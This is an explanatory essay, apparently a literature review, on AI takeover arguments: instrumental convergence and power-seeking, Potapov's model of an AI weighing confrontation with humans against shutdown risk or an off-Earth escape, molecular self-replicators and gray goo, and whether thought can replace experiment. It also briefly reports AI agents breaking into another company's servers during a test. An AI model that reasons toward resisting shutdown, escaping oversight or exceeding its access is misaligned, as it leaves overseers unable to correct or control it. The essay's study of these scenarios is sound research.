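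Another objection is that convergence arguments rely on the unexplained idea that resources "promote" many goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing accounts of promotion do not support the dangerous conclusion.

### From some power to all of it

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: (1) power would help many agents achieve their goals, (2) many agents will pursue power, and (3) they will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. A takeover requires the third. The paper illustrates the distinction with human behavior: most people pursue some money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

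Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He could use the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. In the gamble above, a ceiling only raises the chance of success an AI would require. But an AI that cared enough about people might refuse even if it were certain to win, because it would consider winning worse than carrying on as before.

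Thorstad says the argument needs an AI that gives far too little weight to humans losing control, or that has some other goal strong enough to outweigh that concern. Misalignment alone is not enough, since an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not worrying. He thinks no known case of training gone wrong comes close to what the argument needs, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened.

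He also asked GPT-4o, a language model already old by then, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an instruction, but weaker evidence about what they will do, because an AI can know the right answer and act otherwise. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers soon afterwards could probably have explained why that was wrong. But they were trying to do well on a test, which is a far more limited goal than controlling the world.

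In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad had already raised five challenges to theorems like Turner's. The later paper concludes that these theorems do not establish the third claim either.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He gives an agent random goals and a tree of choices, with chance events along the way, and asks when most goals would favour the choice that brings more power. He makes fewer assumptions than Turner about the agent's goals and surroundings, but still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but says the claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a bank account and a laboratory would each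 let an AI do things the other would not.

The difficulty shrinks as an AI gets closer to absolute power. An option that would let it bring about almost any outcome includes nearly everything the alternatives offer, so it suits nearly every goal. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about AIs with a good chance of getting such power. In the takeover scenarios, the theory is therefore most informative about the last step and least about the early ones, when people could still stop the AI. A ceiling on the AI's goals also gives the least protection at that last step. Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because he thinks it is unclear whether it will be hard to train such tendencies out of an AI.

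### Would an AI protect its goals?

If an AI didn't mind people changing its goals, it would have less reason to resist correction or hide what it wanted. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require it.

Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. She never failed to pursue a goal she had, because nobody had offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal.

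One reader answered with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The reader argued that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and must press the button to get one.

Another reader thought the disagreement depended on how an agent judges the future. An agent that judges every future moment by its current goal will protect that goal, while one that judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then would do well to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. The reader expected developers to build the first kind of AI, because humans are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be too.

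Southan answered that this was plausible but relied on facts about how people build AIs, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for any superintelligence, however alien. The paper's claim is only that AIs could give up their goals without being irrational, not that they will. This matters fairly little for the takeover scenarios, which need only one AI that keeps its goals long enough to act on them.

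### Leaving instead of fighting

Even an AI that wants unlimited resources and doesn't want to be shut down might not need to fight for the Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, points out that most of the energy and matter within reach is off Earth, and that machines can work where people can't live. An AI could cooperate with humans while building industry in space, perhaps on Mars, and gradually depend on them less.

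Potapov starts from a model by another researcher, Saklakov, in which an AI under human control faces a probability p of shutdown at every step. It can remove this risk by confronting humans, at a one-time cost C. In a simple version where the AI gains one unit of value per step, the two choices are worth

comply: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confront: 1 / (1 − γ) − C

Suppose γ is 0.99. If p is 1 percent, complying is worth about 50 and confronting is worth 100 − C, so the AI will choose confrontation if C is less than about 50. If p is 0.1 percent, complying is worth about 91, and the AI will choose confrontation only if C is less than about 9.

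Potapov argues that a realistic way off the planet would change these numbers in favour of peace, even for an AI that was not benevolent. The AI could expect p to fall as it moved its computers and factories out of reach. An early war would also be especially damaging to the AI, because it would cut the AI off from suppliers that it still needed.

The argument is weaker for an AI with little time. Potapov suggests that building an independent industry on Mars might take decades or even a century, and an AI that expected people to replace it next year could not wait that long. Humans might also refuse to let it leave. Potapov acknowledges that neither side could easily make a credible promise, since people might change their minds about cooperating and the AI could not prove that it would never attack.

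If the plan worked, humans would already have lost control of the AI, since nobody could switch it off. The AI would have less reason to fear humans, but it would also lose less in a war with them, because it would no longer need Earth's factories. Potapov does not claim that independence would make the AI friendly, and whether it left people alone would still depend on its goals.

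## Whether self-replicating molecular machines can be built

An AI that wanted to stop depending on people, on Earth or Mars, would need machines that can build more machines. Yudkowsky's plans of 2008 and 2022 rely on microscopic ones, and neither plan can serve as a lower bound if these are impossible. People arguing about them tend to confuse three claims: that tiny self-replicating machines can exist, that diamondoid ones can, and that they would outcompete living things. Someone can accept any one of these claims without the others.

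### Drexler's assembler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and published designs and calculations for them in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules move at random until they collide, and the chemist picks conditions that favor the right product. An assembler would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen place and press it there until a bond formed, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. Millions of such steps could build an object with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it, and that object could be another assembler.

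Small machines can work very quickly because their parts have less far to move. An arm a millionth of the usual length, moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many movements per second. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Robert Freitas, 2000) describes an arm designed by Drexler, which would have about four million atoms and place about a million molecules per second.

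Drexler chose diamondoid parts because they are stiff. Heat makes every small object jitter, and the typical distance that the tip of an arm strays from its intended position is

x = √(kT / s)

where s is the arm's stiffness, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10^-21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times less stiff strays by 0.2 nanometres, so it could easily deliver its molecule to the wrong atom.

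The calculations in *Nanosystems* cover the speed, error rates and energy use of machines that nobody has made. They can show that a design breaks no known physical law, but not that chemists could build the first assembler with tools much cruder than an assembler. Drexler later proposed building one in stages, starting with molecules that assemble themselves into simple machines and using each generation to make a more precise one. Yudkowsky's 2008 plan follows much the same steps, but an AI completes them in about a week, while Drexler thought they would take a large, coordinated engineering effort.

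### Seventy doublings

A bacterium has a mass of about 10^-15 kilograms. To get from one machine of that mass to 1,000 tonnes of them, or 10^6 kilograms, the population must grow by a factor of 10^21, which takes

log2(10^21) ≈ 70 doublings.

Seventy doublings would take 70 days at one doubling a day. Drexler calculated that a molecular factory could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, and at that rate 70 doublings would take about 19 hours.

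The faster figure almost exactly matches the doubling time of the fastest bacteria, which Freitas gives as 15 to 20 minutes. A single bacterium with unlimited food and room would also become 1,000 tonnes of bacteria in about a day. That never happens, because the food runs out, waste builds up and other organisms eat the bacteria. To do better than bacteria, a machine would need to use a wider range of food or have better protection, and a short doubling time would not provide either.

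Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds is also for a factory supplied with power and suitable raw materials, which a free-living machine would have to find for itself.

### The exchange with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of cage-shaped carbon molecules, traced his interest in nanotechnology to *Engines of Creation*, but he came to think that assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 Scientific American article, he argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). He argued that a machine would have to control several atoms at once during a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

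Two years later, Drexler and Smalley debated the question in letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler began by saying that he had never proposed an assembler with fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and as ribosomes do when they build proteins. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them.

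Smalley took this as agreement that fingers would not work, and asked what would replace them. If the replacement was something like an enzyme, he argued, the machine would need water inside it, a supply of enzymes, and a way to detect damaged ones. Chemistry in water also could not produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials that modern technology depends on. If the machine worked without water, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

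Drexler answered that his factories would have computers, conveyor belts and positioning arms, much like an ordinary factory, and no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and an assembler would add control over where each reaction happened. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would also prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change it or build something else.

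In the last letter, Smalley argued that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the one its designer wanted. He compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He thought that controlling a reaction required many other atoms to surround the reacting ones in the right arrangement, which again meant something like an enzyme and a liquid for it to work in.

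Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs did not use them. Smalley's point about the short list was harder to answer because it needed to be tested by experiment, and Drexler had mainly calculations.

Drexler's supporters saw the exchange as a success. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. This has not happened, though molecular assembly may still be possible.

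### The 2006 review

Congress asked for an independent opinion on a narrower question, whether self-assembling molecules could be useful in manufacturing. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that they could, and also considered the kind of machines Drexler described.

One of its concerns was that errors accumulate. If each of n steps goes wrong with a small probability e, and nothing corrects the errors, the chance of a flawless product is

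(1 − e)^n ≈ exp(−en)

Freitas estimates that a simple free-standing assembler would need at least 70 million atoms. If each atom takes one step and one step in a million goes wrong, an average copy would have 70 errors, and practically no copy would be perfect. With one error in a billion steps, about 93 percent of copies would be perfect. Cells survive much higher error rates because they check for errors, replace damaged parts and tolerate many mistakes. Drexler also planned for spare parts and designs that tolerate faults. This calculation is therefore a reason to expect such safeguards in any working assembler, but it doesn't prove that none can work.

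The committee found that Drexler based his arguments on accepted science, but that researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the tools needed to make these structures did not exist yet. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

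It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of elevators that would run from the ground into space on a very strong cable. People have since built the rockets but not the elevators.

### Placing atoms by 2026

In 1990, researchers at IBM slid xenon atoms across a surface to spell out the company's initials. An assembler has to attach atoms firmly and then let go, which is harder. The best results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another long-standing advocate of assemblers.

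A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The company CBN reverses this by scattering upright molecules over one surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool. CBN's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes using such a tool to remove a single chosen hydrogen atom.

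The next step was to add atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with tools that each carry a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to prepare a site, then brought the site and the tool together until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they separated the chip and the tool, the tool's bond to the carbon broke and the pair stayed on the chip. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

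In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon with no prepared sites. They also redesigned it to remove silicon atoms.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
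| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

Doing the first four operations in sequence makes a pattern of eight carbon atoms. Multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the pattern without a mistake. The largest pattern Cowie and colleagues made was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

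Future Timeline (2026), a website about emerging technology, presents the carbon result as a way around the old objection that atoms would stick to the tool, and it is, at least for this reaction. The experiments also worked in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. But the difference between 93 percent on prepared silicon and 54 percent on bare silicon gives Smalley some support, since the tool was the same and only the surrounding atoms had changed. The list of reliable reactions has grown but is still short.

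This is very far from a machine that copies itself. An 18-atom pattern is about a four-millionth the size of Freitas's simplest assembler, and it has no moving parts. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool delivers one pair of atoms, and then the researchers move to a new tool. Chemists make the tools by ordinary methods. A self-replicating version would have to make its own tools and the arms, motors and controls that move them.

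Others are working on scale and automation, though none of their products can build anything. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). A group at MIT has arranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal in a planned pattern, as Haikelson (2026) reports on the Israeli news site ynet. The US Department of Energy has described a project that would use mechanosynthesis to sharpen microscope tips, a small example of using atomic tools to make better ones.

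### Proteins and DNA

Machines made from biological molecules are more advanced. By 2006, researchers had altered a natural rotating protein so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Scientists have also learned to design proteins that do not exist in nature, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the designed proteins are made by ribosomes, usually inside living cells, rather than by one another, so production, the step that matters most for self-replication, still depends on biology.

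DNA is easier to design with because its strands pair up according to simple rules. Researchers choose sequences that fold into a particular shape when mixed, and have made boxes, flasks and a device that targeted tumours in mice. A team at New York University has made small DNA rafts that act as templates for copies of themselves, but the team had to supply ready-made pieces and change the temperature and light in each round.

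Chemists can also make moving parts without either material. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, carries it across and releases it in response to changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid. Molecular "cars" have raced at up to 300 nanometres an hour, a speed at which crossing the width of a finger would take about eight years. These are all components or demonstrations, and nobody has yet combined such components into a system that gathers raw materials and builds all its own parts.

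### The diamondoid critique

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into how close anyone had come to building Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria". titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase in 2021, but that real research lay behind the idea. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to have large numbers of tools assembling things in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

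Almost all of the project's published work was theoretical. In one study, researchers simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off too, and the best version failed four times out of five. The study also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. In a later simulation, the tool left the carbon in place every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

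Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had been a critic of Drexler's ideas. The team spent ten months on diamond, got only a few blurry images of the surface, and then switched to silicon. A silicon surface is easy to clean, and pressing a damaged microscope tip into it can restore the tip. Diamond is so hard that the team had to repair the tip on a separate piece of metal and bring it back each time.

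From this, titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, and that any nanofactory would probably not be diamondoid. Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. An earlier forecast also gives some reason for caution, since Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

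The 2026 experiments have made part of the critique out of date. In 2023, titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard and that the field was fairly dead, and Moriarty said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with such a microscope. Cowie and colleagues have now placed such pairs hundreds of times and built upwards from them, using a tool related to the simulated one. But they worked on silicon, as Moriarty's experience would suggest. Nobody has yet done the same on diamond, let alone built a diamondoid machine.

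Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the progress of human scientists was irrelevant because the scenario is about what a million superintelligences could do. He put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid factory is physically possible at about 80 percent, while titotal put it at no more than 10 percent. They nearly agreed about replicators made of any material. Kokotajlo gave 95 percent to a factory far more versatile than ordinary life, and titotal gave over 95 percent to some replicator more impressive than bacteria, without knowing how much more impressive. Even Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 percent chance that AIs would build the diamondoid kind, since something easier would probably be good enough. Their main remaining disagreement was about how quickly AIs could do the necessary experiments.

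So the case against diamondoid does not apply to small replicators in general. In comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, titotal said that it examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

### What living cells prove

The most common reply to doubts about nanotechnology is that it already exists in living cells, which show that tiny self-replicating machines are possible. MIRI made this argument using algae as its example. The smallest cells that can live independently have about the same mass as Freitas's simplest assembler, so his estimate of its mass is at least plausible for a replicator.

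Cells provide less evidence about diamondoid machines because the two work so differently. A cell's parts are soft and find one another by drifting in water, pushed by the same random motion that an assembler has to resist. Replacing proteins with stiff parts in a vacuum would increase strength and precision, but would give up a method of construction that has worked for billions of years.

No living thing builds itself out of diamond. This is only weak evidence that such an organism is impossible, since evolution proceeds by small changes to things that already work, and there may be no series of useful small changes leading from a bacterium to a diamond machine. MIRI says that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of strength and energy efficiency, which may well be right, but a stronger material helps a replicator only if the replicator can make more of it.

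An AI could avoid the problem by building with proteins or modifying living cells. These certainly work, but the resulting machines would need water, suitable food and a narrow range of temperatures. They would also face the organisms that already eat, infect and compete with cells. Living cells are evidence that self-replicating machines can be built, but the more closely an AI's machines resemble cells, the less reason there is to assume they would beat ordinary life.

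### Would they outcompete life?

In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that Freitas quotes, Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the gray goo problem.

To outcompete a plant, a machine would have to be better at both surviving and copying itself. Solar panels convert much more sunlight than most leaves, but they are made in factories, while a leaf grows from air, water and a few minerals at ordinary temperatures. Freitas estimated that early designs would use about 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of machine. Living things, which have evolved to be efficient over a very long time, use about 38 megajoules to capture a kilogram of carbon.

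Freitas worked out several limits on how fast gray goo could spread.

Most of the planet is ordinary rock, which contains far too little usable energy to run self-replicating molecular machines. They would have to get their energy from sunlight or from living things, which would also supply carbon.

Scarce materials are another limit. The published designs that Freitas examined use eight chemical elements, some scarce in both living things and rock. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less sulphur. The more recent post *grey goo is unlikely* makes the same point from biology, where a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

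Then there is waste heat. Suppose the machines converted all the living matter on Earth, about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's formula gives about 5 × 10^23 joules of heat for the last doubling. An Earth with an average surface temperature of 27°C would radiate about 5 × 10^16 watts more than it received from the Sun, so getting rid of the heat would take

5 × 10^23 / 5 × 10^16 = 10^7 seconds, or about four months.

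Adding the earlier doublings brings the total to about seven months. To keep the warming to about 4°C, the machines would need about 20 months. Finishing in days would boil the water in the organisms they consumed. Drexler's "matter of days" is therefore possible only with machines that waste far less energy. Drexler calculated that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be achievable in theory, which would largely remove this limit, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

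Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect gray goo early enough for people to respond, because fast machines would be hot and slow ones would take many months. He also thought gray goo was very unlikely to arise by accident, since designing a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would take long and deliberate effort. This is less reassuring if a misaligned AI sets out to design such a machine.

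### Machines that live on air

Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would use sunlight and elements from the air. Freitas considered similar machines, which he called "gray dust". He found that one a thousandth of a millimetre across would take about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to collect what it needed for a copy.

A rough energy calculation gives the same answer. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a machine with the mass of a bacterium needs 10^-7 joules to copy itself. If it catches 100 watts of sunlight per square metre over 10^-12 square metres and uses a tenth of it, it has 10^-11 watts to work with, so each copy takes 10,000 seconds. Seventy doublings would then take about eight days of continuous sunshine, compared with 19 hours at the speed of Drexler's factory. Nights and clouds would make it longer.

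The raw materials are a bigger difficulty. Yudkowsky's machines use carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which air can supply. Freitas compared the composition of three published diamondoid parts, and only one consisted mainly of these elements. The other two were more than half silicon, which air contains only as a trace of dust. Freitas thought that building replicators almost entirely from those four elements would be very difficult, but possible in theory.

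His limit on heat offers little protection against a takeover, because an AI would not have to convert the whole biosphere. Making 1,000 tonnes of machines at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release 10^14 joules, less than the Earth receives from the Sun in a thousandth of a second. Satellites would not detect the warming. People would have to look for the machines directly, by sampling air, water and soil, and would need a way to stop any they found.

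*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field, repeats Freitas's view that such defences, which nobody has yet built, should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected to relying on them. He had already warned that a shield powerful enough to find and destroy replicators could itself attack living things.

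## Whether thinking could replace laboratory work

Even if physics allows self-replicating molecular machines, someone has to work out how to build the first one. Yudkowsky's 2008 plan allows about a week for this, including shipping time. The AI therefore has to do nearly all of the research internally, with almost no trial and error, which is the most disputed step in the plan.

### The alien message

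Yudkowsky defended the idea in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about one bit per second, a bit being a single yes or no. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which encode a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have a good theory of the laws of the strange world in the pictures, and later pictures hold few surprises.

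The senders are slow, not very intelligent aliens who run our universe as a simulation. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and break out by much the same steps as the AI in the 2008 plan. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

The humans stand for the AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But at that rate 20 bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

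Speed is the other half of the case. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If it waits an hour for a chemical reaction, it has 114 years to plan what to do with the result. In the story, half a billion years of thinking fit into three days, which is a speedup of about 60 billion times. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, more recently put the speedup at 10,000 times or more. At 10,000 times, the AI would have about 190 years to think in a week.

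titotal wrote a long reply to the claim about the apple. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. A webcam would show them falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To measure that attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus with enormous lead balls, shielded from the slightest draught. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained no theory of gravity at all.

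Yudkowsky said only that the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps without favouring it, so titotal was attacking a somewhat stronger claim. An AI with internet access could also look the theory up. But titotal's general point, that more data helps only if it bears on the question, does apply to the takeover scenarios, and Yudkowsky agrees that a bit with no connection to some quantity reveals nothing about it. The scenarios therefore depend heavily on whether published experiments contain enough information to predict how an untried molecular machine will behave, which nobody knows.

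### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks intelligence cannot replace laboratory work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog The Technium, he responds to an early version of the scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and has its nanotechnology two days later. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief, which he considers mistaken, that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism to get results sooner. Simulations don't remove the delay, he argues, because somebody has to check them against the real process, which takes as long as that process does.

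Kelly does expect AI to accelerate science. In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that imagination and persistence often matter more than IQ. A superintelligence would presumably have plenty of both, so this is less of a problem for the scenario than his point about experiments, which Yudkowsky has to answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of it in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also in the supplement. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on a horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour in the shop, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of a project and the rest goes s times faster, then

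speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However fast thinking becomes, it can't speed up a project by more than a factor of 1/w, where w is the fraction of the original time spent on unavoidable waiting. If that fraction is a tenth, even infinitely fast thought makes the project only ten times faster. Research that would take humans 20 years fits into a week only if the waiting is less than about a thousandth of the total.

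Yudkowsky and Soares reply that w isn't fixed. A clever enough researcher might find the answer in old results, think of a quicker test, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. It might also build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. Engineers gave GPS satellites, for example, one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

People who argue that thinking could replace laboratory work have a favourite example in Einstein. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, so careful thinkers could tell that the theory was right before the eclipse observations of 1919. This shows how much someone can learn from existing data. But astronomers had spent many decades collecting that data, and there is no comparable record for machines that nobody has built.

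A less extreme view is that thought can replace some laboratory work, at a price. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat research effort as a combination of thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

Under this formula, if thinking increases a thousandfold while laboratories stay the same, research effort rises to about 126 times its original level. A millionfold increase raises it to about 16,000 times. The formula has no ceiling because it assumes that more thought can always make up for a shortage of equipment, whereas the shopping formula assumes that it never can. How far thought can replace equipment probably varies from one problem to another.

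MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, or far more. Even a century's progress in a decade is a long way from developing a new technology in a week. They also point out that overall progress could be rapid even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Rapid average progress therefore wouldn't much help an AI that needs one particular machine, unless it can switch to a plan that relies on the faster fields.

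### The cost of simulating matter

If an AI could simulate its designs accurately enough, it could do its trial and error on a computer. Physicists know the equations that govern ordinary matter, but solving them exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, because every electron affects every other. A computer that divides space into ten points in each direction has to store 10^(3N) numbers to describe N electrons, so each additional electron multiplies the storage needed by a thousand. Describing the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, would take 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

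Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common one grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one with the fourth power. Suppose the common one takes 1 minute for 100 electrons and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
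| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 10,000 atoms and several times as many electrons. Chemists do simulate whole proteins, but with crude methods that treat atoms rather like balls on springs. Researchers tune these methods to match experiments, and most versions can't show chemical bonds forming or breaking, which an assembler has to control. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues from this that even a superintelligence would have to build and test its designs.

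An AI might find better approximations, and quantum computers may eventually handle some of these problems well. The enormous number for table salt comes from one crude method, and doesn't prove that every accurate method needs as much computing. Experts can also be wrong about what computers can't do quickly. Many had assumed that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, until OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. That result is a reason not to assume today's methods are the best possible, though it doesn't make molecules any easier to simulate.

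An AI also needs only one design that works, so it can avoid designs whose behaviour is hard to calculate.

### Pinball

Some things are unpredictable even with unlimited computing power. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits certain abilities, however intelligent the agent. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. A companion essay, *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, uses the example of a ball bouncing off round bumpers.

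Suppose that each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by five. An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows after 12 bounces to

10^-10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres

or roughly the width of the ball. By then, nobody can say which bumper it will hit next. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would buy only about four more bounces.

Good pinball players limit the effects of chaos by keeping the ball away from the bumpers when they can. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argued that a good AI plan would not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Drexler's designs are consistent with this, since he chose stiff parts so that random motion would matter less. Chaos is therefore a weaker objection to a well-designed machine than to a plan that depends on the weather or on what thousands of people will do next month.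 It is more of a problem for the first, protein-like stage of Yudkowsky's plan, whose soft parts would drift in liquid.

### AlphaFold as a test

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 largely solved the first problem in the 2008 plan. It can predict the shapes of most proteins, often about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them, and researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one.

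AlphaFold was a success for Yudkowsky's side, since a program far below superintelligence did on ordinary hardware what critics had doubted a superintelligence could do. It avoided the simulation by learning from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly half a century, and from comparing related proteins in different species. Kelly could also claim it as an example, because without those experiments it would have had nothing to learn from.

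The results have been useful but much less dramatic than the scenario. Biologists now look up structures that once took years to determine, newer programs predict how proteins attach to other molecules, and others design proteins that do not exist in nature. After six years, nobody has built a molecular assembler. This doesn't refute the 2008 plan, because Yudkowsky was describing an AI that surpassed humans at everything, and AlphaFold can't plan anything. But protein folding turned out to be a smaller part of the problem than the plan implied.

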